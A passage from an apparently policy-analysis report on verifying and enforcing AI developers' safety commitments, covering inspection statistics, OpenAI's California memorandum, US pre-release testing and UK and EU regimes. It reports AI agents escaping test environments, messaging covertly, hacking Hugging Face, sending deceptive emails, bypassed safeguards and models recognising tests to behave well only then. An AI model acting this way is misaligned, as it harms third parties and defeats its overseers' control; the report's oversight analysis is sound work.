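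The verifier also needs enough staff to carry out the inspections it promises. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that learns from missing audits whether the inspector is able to inspect at all. With so few qualified AI evaluators, developers could soon learn that the verifier can't keep to an ambitious inspection schedule.

The parties should announce the rate of inspections but keep the dates secret. Avenhaus describes a 1997 complaint by Munich's treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. One likely reason was that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and avoided them. Similarly, a developer that knows an audit is scheduled for March can comply only in March. A fixed quota causes a similar problem, because once a verifier has used both of its inspections for the year, the developer knows it won't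 face another until January.

### How many records to read

During an inspection, the verifier usually reads a sample of the records. Suppose 1% of the records have a fault, such as an alert that nobody reviewed. The chance that one random record is clean is 0.99, so the chance that *n* random records are all clean is 0.99^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the verifier needs 0.99^*n* to be no more than 0.05, which takes at least 299 records.

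These figures are illustrative, but the method applies to any large set of records. The required sample size hardly depends on the total, so 299 records are enough whether there are 30,000 or three million. The verifier has to draw the sample at random from a complete list, because a developer that supplies the sample can leave out the faulty records. The verifier also has to be able to recognize faults. If it catches only 60% of the faults in the records it reads, it needs a sample of 498.

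Finding no faults in 299 randomly chosen records makes it unlikely that 1% or more of all records are faulty, but a sample of that size can easily miss rarer faults. If one record in 10,000 describes a serious incident, the sample has only a 3% chance of including such a record. To find a single secret training run, a verifier would do better to examine the largest computing jobs, question staff and follow up gaps in the chip-hours.

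Repeating a partial check raises the chance of finding a fault that persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor that checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those it checks. That auditor has a 32% chance of finding a particular faulty control in one audit, and about 69% over three annual audits. Three years is a long time to leave a faulty control in place at an AI company, so the auditor should check the most important controls every time and sample the rest.

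### How much an alarm proves

A verifier can also report a breach that didn't happen. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of developers are in breach, and that a test catches 80% of breaches but wrongly flags 10% of compliant developers. About 70% of the developers it flags would then be compliant.

Out of 1,000 developers, 50 are in breach, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 40 of the 135 flagged developers, or about 30%, are in breach, so a flagged developer is more likely to be complying than in breach.

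The verifier then gives those 135 developers a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. It flags 32 of the 40 in breach and about 9.5 of the 95 that comply, so about 77% of developers flagged twice are in breach. But requiring two alarms means the verifier misses 18 of the 50 breaches instead of 10. A sensible policy would let one alarm trigger a closer look and reserve serious consequences for a confirmed breach.

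False alarms become a problem in large computing clusters. Kimpson's sensor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many connected chips raise them together, since training a large model takes thousands of chips at once.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. Suppose inspections wrongly flag 10% of compliant developers, and each of them pays the full $200 million penalty. In the first row of the deterrence table, each inspection would cost a cheating developer $120 million on average and a compliant one $20 million. Only the $100 million difference deters cheating, so the verifier has to inspect at least 50% of the time instead of 42%. A quick and fair way to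 contest an alarm would bring that figure back down.

### Where the model breaks down

Verifiers rarely know how much a developer could gain from a breach. Releasing a model first might bring in billions, or a company's leaders might believe that the company's survival depends on being first. If the gain in the first example is $150 million instead of $50 million, no inspection rate is high enough to deter a breach. A verifier that relies on the developer's estimate of the gain will probably inspect too little.

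The model is also a poor guide to catastrophic harm. In the first example, the verifier catches only a quarter of breaches. That is enough to deter a company that does the calculation correctly, but not one that is reckless or mistaken, and no penalty can deter an accident such as the failure of OpenAI's monitors to start. A company also can't pay more than it owns, however much damage it does. If a single breach could be disastrous, the verifier should check the safeguard every time, before the dangerous step, even when occasional inspections would satisfy the formula.

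Unclear rules lower the detection probability, *d*, because the verifier must both find the conduct and establish that it was a breach. A developer can therefore lower *d* by keeping the wording vague, even if it hides nothing. If inspectors find the conduct 60% of the time but a court or committee agrees that it broke the rules in only half of those cases, *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the required inspection rate doubles to 0.83.

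Correlated tests are probably the most serious problem in checking AI. Two independent tests that each catch 60% of breaches would together catch 84%. But if a model recognizes every test and behaves well each time, tests after the first add nothing. Similarly, two alarms with the same cause are no stronger evidence of a breach than one. Verifiers should therefore combine kinds of evidence that fail for different reasons. A model that recognizes every test can't change a cloud company's bill, and an engineer who lies in an interview can't easily fake the current running through a chip. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from chip features to whistleblowers. They expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research improves them, whereas interviews and whistleblower programs need relatively little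 preparation.

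## What follows a breach

When a verifier reports a breach, someone else has to decide what to do about it, but many AI agreements don't specify who decides or how they can respond. The White House Accord, for example, has no penalties. If an agreement has no intermediate steps, the injured side can only complain, which the other side can ignore, or sue, which may take years.

A better agreement has remedies that become more severe if earlier ones fail. The table lists seven steps and compares them to California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

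| Step | Who may trigger it | Proof it should need | What California's memorandum provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a suspected breach | Either party, or the verifier | A reason for suspicion, citing the clause and the facts | No procedure |
| Written explanation | Whoever gave notice | The same | Regular meetings; no deadline for answering an allegation |
| Time to repair | Whoever gave notice | An admission, or evidence that a breach is more likely than not | None |
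| Outside review | The government or the board committee | A disputed fact or a failed repair | Experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only for certain corporate changes |
| Suspension of a release | The board committee or a named official | Credible evidence of serious danger, whoever is at fault | The nonprofit's safety committee may halt a release; the attorney general may not |
| Termination | The injured party | A serious breach that the other side has failed to repair | Only if both sides consent in writing |
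| Penalty | A court or regulator | A breach proved at a hearing | None |

The first two steps need little proof because a mistaken notice creates only a few days' work for the developer. The notice should also require the developer to preserve its records, since many systems delete logs automatically. Giving the developer time to repair a breach makes sense when the breach can be undone, as with a late report. After an incident that cannot be undone, such as a hack, the developer should have to fix the cause and show that the fix works.

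Suspension is the fifth step on the ladder, but an emergency may require it first. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million, and releasing a model with a serious flaw would cause $2 billion of harm. If the delay would prevent that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flaw is above 5%. A court would want far stronger evidence before punishing anyone, so a clause that allows suspension only after a breach is proven will often delay it too long.

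Termination hurts a developer that is selling to the government, but a developer in a testing agreement may want it, because the government loses its access. California's requirement of mutual consent prevents OpenAI from ending its agreement on its own.

Penalties are hard to create by contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that only punishes, so any sum the contract sets for a breach has to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. A government that receives a safety report late has no obvious financial loss, so penalties for safety breaches come mainly from statutes. These penalties deter only if they are large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

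### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's central undertaking is that, on safety and security, its directors will consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The memorandum from the California Attorney General says they may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Anyone can check that the company's charter contains this rule, but proving that a director broke it is much harder, because a director who wants an early release can argue that the mission depends on OpenAI staying ahead of less careful rivals.

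The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power, because it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. It doesn't have to prove a breach first. The memorandum doesn't mention halting a test, but the committee oversees safety in "model development" as well as deployment, so it could probably require that too. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

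OpenAI also promised that within a year of the recapitalization, at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same requirement. Without such directors, the people who supervise the company on the nonprofit's behalf also run the company's board. The company must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, but the memorandum doesn't specify what the report should contain.

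The memorandum gives California's attorney general some rights to information. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, with "timely information" about operations. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its power to appoint directors, or a move out of California. He can demand information material to those changes. But the memorandum imposes no duty to report a safety incident and gives him no right to inspect systems or logs.

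*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports critics' view that the for-profit company could still end up in charge in several ways. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal was meant to give the safety committee a "pretty active role."

### How OpenAI has performed

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because it had seen no public sign of a breach. It called three potentially noncompliant, including the mission-only duty, and rated the other four partial, uncertain or not yet due. The group considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so it had good reason to report any clear breach it found. But it could confirm compliance on only five of the 20 commitments, which suggests that outsiders can check little of the agreement.

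Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, is the best evidence that the safety committee uses its power. He said the committee had formally requested model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public doesn't know why the committee requested the two delays or how long they lasted. Kolter reported no pushback from OpenAI, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if the company refused a request.

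The committee may also lack the staff to find problems by itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

By September, OpenAI had not published an annual report or named the second nonprofit-only director, whose appointment was due in late October. It had added two directors in July, but each joined both boards. Missing the October deadline would be the easiest breach of the memorandum to prove, since a list of directors would be enough evidence. Even so, the memorandum provides no formal step between asking a question at a quarterly meeting and filing a lawsuit.

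### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, followed about two months of warning signs. According to Not For Private Gain, models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand the significance.

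On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed hacking tests three days later, and the agents found another way to communicate.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code over a weekend. OpenAI didn't realize that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI later called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times.

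It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. A power to halt is useful only if the committee hears about danger early enough, and it was needed when the decisions of 27 June and 7 July were made. An agreement could require tests to stop automatically after any escape and restart only with the committee's approval.

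Afterwards, governments and OpenAI improvised much of the ladder of responses. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and says it strengthened its safeguards. It also paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire (*California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). OpenAI decided whether to let the reviewers in and when to resume training. A ladder agreed beforehand could have given someone else a say in both decisions.

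### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization. The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

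The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of escapes in the weeks before the attack, despite assuring the public that it kept tests under constant oversight.

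California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the more than 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both defendants, the penalties would exceed $85 million. If it instead counted each of 80 incidents, they would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so the order could matter much more than the penalties. Any penalty on the OpenAI Foundation would also come out of charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

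OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out over an industry-wide problem has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorized access by their own models. But OpenAI could still have handled the problem carelessly. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

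The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. The complaint describes its response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to a June incident in which an agent hacked an Australian government health statistics portal. A clause listing the records OpenAI must produce after an incident, with a deadline, would have made this dispute much narrower.

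OpenAI itself supplied the count of 80 incidents, so other developers may conclude that they should report less. An agreement can counter this by reducing the penalty for breaches that a developer reports promptly and raising it for breaches that it conceals.

### Why the memorandum is not the basis of the suit

California's two claims are under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute, according to the complaint's title page, and neither is for breach of OpenAI's undertakings. Both laws apply even to businesses that have never signed anything with the attorney general. Attorney General Bonta could bring a claim under the memorandum in the same court, because the memorandum sends disputes to San Francisco Superior Court.

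The most likely explanation is that the memorandum mostly governs who makes decisions at OpenAI. It doesn't require the company to monitor tests or isolate dangerous models. The mission-only duty binds directors, but employees made many of the decisions that led to the attack, and Bonta would have to prove what directors knew and considered. The memorandum also sets no penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law does. Bonta kept all of these options when he signed the memorandum, because it expressly reserves all his rights.

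OpenAI may still have broken its undertakings. Bonta may add a claim later, and the lawsuit could supply the evidence. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent that. For now, California is relying on subpoenas and a lawsuit to get information that the memorandum could have required OpenAI to provide within days.

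The memorandum does give the attorney general one drastic option if OpenAI's information was false. He could argue that his consent to the recapitalization no longer holds, because he agreed not to object on condition that the information was accurate and left out no material facts. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. But unwinding the deal would be very disruptive, since investors have relied on the new structure and the nonprofit's own stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. The threat is therefore hardly credible for an ordinary breach, such as a late report.

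### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A developer can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract, but usually only the parties can enforce it. Hugging Face, for example, didn't sign California's memorandum, so it isn't a party. A government that wants a company to keep its promise, rather than pay damages for breaking it, should say in the contract that a court may order performance. The contract should also specify the conduct, such as running monitors during every test, so that a judge has something definite to order.

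California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes some voluntary plans binding without a contract. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. By comparison, California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its current suit.

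Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, which limits the law's effect. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and OpenAI responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

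A company can also publish a weaker plan. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models used internally and commits the company to working with outside evaluators. The newer one mostly covers released models and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, a failure in internal testing like the one in July could be harder to penalize. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026), and a developer would find it harder to weaken rules written by the state.

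Laws against deceiving the public are the third way a promise can become enforceable. If a company says it monitors every test and doesn't, the statement can be unlawful even though the company had no duty to monitor. According to Headwaters Wire, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can use the same law. Four nonprofits used it against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

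The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. According to Myrow, it opened an industry-wide investigation in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, and such investigations can take years.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order setting out what the company must do, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. An order could therefore turn a safety pledge into a duty the FTC can enforce.

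Deception law gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that never mentions monitoring can't mislead anyone about it. Requiring developers to publish a plan, as SB 53 does, prevents complete silence. But developers could still publish a plan that commits them to little unless someone else sets its minimum contents.

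## Government testing of models before release

Testing models before release may let a government find some dangers before they hurt anyone. By contrast, California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But testing depends on the developer handing over an unreleased model, which no US federal law requires.

### One model, step by step

Suppose an American developer plans to release a new model to selected customers on 1 October and to everyone else a few weeks later. It may have a testing agreement with CAISI, and it may also take part in the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The texts of the agreement and the framework are secret, but the Federal Register published the full order, Executive Order 14409, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The table combines the order with what officials and reporters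 have disclosed about the other two.

| Step | What a participating developer does | What it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | To ask at all |
| Delivery | Gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Any access; apparently also a version with safeguards off |
| Tests | Lets officials test the model, reportedly in a high-security environment | Unclear while the terms are secret |
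| Feedback | Receives whatever results officials choose to share | To change the model |
| Release | Launches the model, first to partners it selected with the government | To wait for approval, according to the order |

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer may be unable to tell whether its model is covered without asking. The order deals only with cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous because it could help someone make a pathogen.

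In the order, the 30 days end with the model's release to "other trusted partners", organizations that get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure, though news reports often describe them as ending with public release. In the example, the government could have the model from 1 September, and the public would wait longer than 30 days. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that delivered the model on 29 September would satisfy the wording.

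Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes this as a change from testing early checkpoints. Testing a nearly final model makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it gives developers less time to fix serious problems.

Nolan also reports that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review, which seems to refer to the developer's own employees. If so, this is probably the framework's most burdensome term, since developers use their newest models in their own research. It could also be one of the most useful, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still internal to OpenAI.

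The developer may launch the model on 1 October regardless of the test results, because the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government also has few firm duties. It must protect the developer's secrets, but it must share test results only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials asked for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could refuse but couldn't sue under the order.

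### CAISI's agreements

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It announced that it would get access to major new models before and after their release and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. When CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST emphasized national security and the state of international AI competition. Outsiders don't have the texts of the agreements, so they can't tell whether the developers' duties changed along with the emphasis.

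The announcement's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret. It averages about two a month since August 2024, a lot for a small agency. But NIST didn't break the figure down by company, separate pre-release tests from post-release ones, or disclose how many evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), although NIST had already emailed it to subscribers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials ordered the removal. In June, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, but CAISI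 kept testing models internally.

CAISI had been the main civilian body that told the public how advanced models performed, and security agencies are less likely to do that. OpenAI was among the companies that urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. A developer might prefer a tester it already knows, or one it expects to be less likely to delay a release. The signed version of the order still gave the Commerce Department a role by adding the commerce secretary to the officials whom the security agencies must consult, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

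### The unpublished framework

BGR also found that a May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and gave officials until 1 August to design the framework. They met the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft.

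On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nolan's source said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will run the reviews.

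The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It first received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted, as screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show. The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

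In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the letter. The list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cites the privacy of presidential communications and a law about sharing cybersecurity information. It withheld other records to protect developers' confidential customer lists.

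Officials have also defended the secrecy in public, saying that some tests may contain classified information and that the document is still evolving, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* and The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). A White House spokesperson told TechRadar that officials wouldn't "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone.

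Secrecy makes sense for the tests and the customer lists, but not for who runs a review, when it ends or what results are possible. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A document that is still changing can be published with a date and a version number, and the government has already discussed this one with competing companies.

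Smaller developers also have a commercial complaint. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source, so their rivals may have to guess at the rules. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their makers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will switch to closed models that look "government-approved". Even companies that want a review don't know whether they can submit an open model. The Daily Signal reported in August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

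In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market groups R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, so the objection extends beyond the administration's usual opponents.

### How two Anthropic models were withdrawn

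The government took its most forceful action before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

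Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already perform the same tasks, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat. A senior official told Politico anonymously that the order was "a last resort" after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

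The department lifted the controls after nineteen days. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations.

CAISI, part of the same department, had a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout this period. An agreement that specified what happens when someone defeats a released model's safeguards could have given both sides a procedure to follow. For example, it could have required CAISI to reproduce the attack within 48 hours and compare the results with other models on sale, and required the developer to restrict the affected feature in the meantime.

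### Does a voluntary system then work as licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that no single step creates a license, but that other developers could not treat the government's requests as optional once it had forced Anthropic's models off the market.

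Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it acts and faces consequences if it acts without it. The best evidence on whether AI companies need permission comes from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI launched the model the next day. Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that Anthropic had not been a special case.

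The government's list of withheld records supports this reading. It includes 28 messages to AI labs about which partners officials had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and five weeks before the framework was finished. The list doesn't identify the model discussed in that message, but officials seem to have been approving partners before they had agreed on rules for doing so.

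The evidence about penalties is more mixed. Anthropic can't have been punished for skipping a review under a framework that did not exist. The department acted on a reported flaw in a released model, which is closer to a product recall. But the official's remark about "begging" suggests that Anthropic's resistance contributed to the decision. To get its products back, Anthropic also had to promise to coordinate on future models, which had previously been voluntary.

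The order's disclaimer carries some legal weight. Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no statute behind it. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review argues that export-control law applies awkwardly to a deployed model, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Even so, a developer may not want to wait for a court. In an illustrative case where a two-week delay costs $60 million and a forced withdrawal would cost $600 million, the developer should accept the delay whenever it thinks refusing carries more than a 10% chance of withdrawal. Using a legally doubtful power once can raise a developer's estimate of that chance, making it much more likely to agree to later requests.

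The system worked much like licensing for OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July, but it is less certain that it did for the industry as a whole. Open models are outside the framework, and Google's decision to share its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July would fit either a voluntary system or a coercive one. There is also less evidence since August. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but OpenAI has a reason to say so because it will need the government's goodwill again. The argument would be much weaker if a leading developer released a covered model without a review and suffered no consequences. Outsiders might not notice, because neither side has to disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

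The system lacks the protections that applicants for an ordinary license get, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, and an appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing for this reason. OpenAI objected more mildly that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, subject to disclosure and review by judges.

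### Britain's voluntary agreements

The British government created its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal power to demand access to models. The institute relies on developers' cooperation, including through published but not legally binding memoranda of understanding signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The memoranda provide for joint work but don't specify how many days the institute gets for testing or which models a company must hand over. A developer can therefore refuse access without breaking the law or, in most cases, a promise.

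The institute still gets leading models. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and important safeguards off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute attributes the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors and is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring.

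A government tester can cause the kind of harm it is trying to prevent. When a developer delivers a model with its safeguards off, the agreement should state who secures the test environment, who can stop a test, and who informs and compensates any victims.

Britain's access also depends partly on the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the June order lets the US government preview models before anyone else. Conner asks whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its early access even if no developer chose to withdraw it.

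### The EU's code and the law behind it

Developers can choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they must obey the AI Act, the law behind it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and must show by other means that it complies, whereas signatories can point to the code.

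The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

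The second exception could excuse many developers while evaluators are scarce. Requiring developers to show that they had offered a reasonable fee and enough time would narrow it. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, including one with the fewest safeguards. However, Charnock and colleagues found that the code does not define "appropriate" access.

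In the European Union, a developer sends a report on a model's risks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, around the time of launch. The developer does not need official approval to release the model. The EU is therefore less able than the US government to prevent a dangerous release, but developers can read its rules and penalties in advance.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office said that during the first year it would help signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment rather than treat them as in breach. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027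 to comply. The amount of outside testing the code produces will probably depend on how strictly the Commission interprets "similarly safe" and how hard it expects developers to look for an evaluator.

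## Checking how a government uses a model

A developer that sells a model to an army needs assurance about how the model is used. Anthropic had little beyond the Pentagon's word when their dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic could not read the prompts that officials entered, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Monitoring software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The Pentagon, by contrast, could test each new Claude model before approving it for use.

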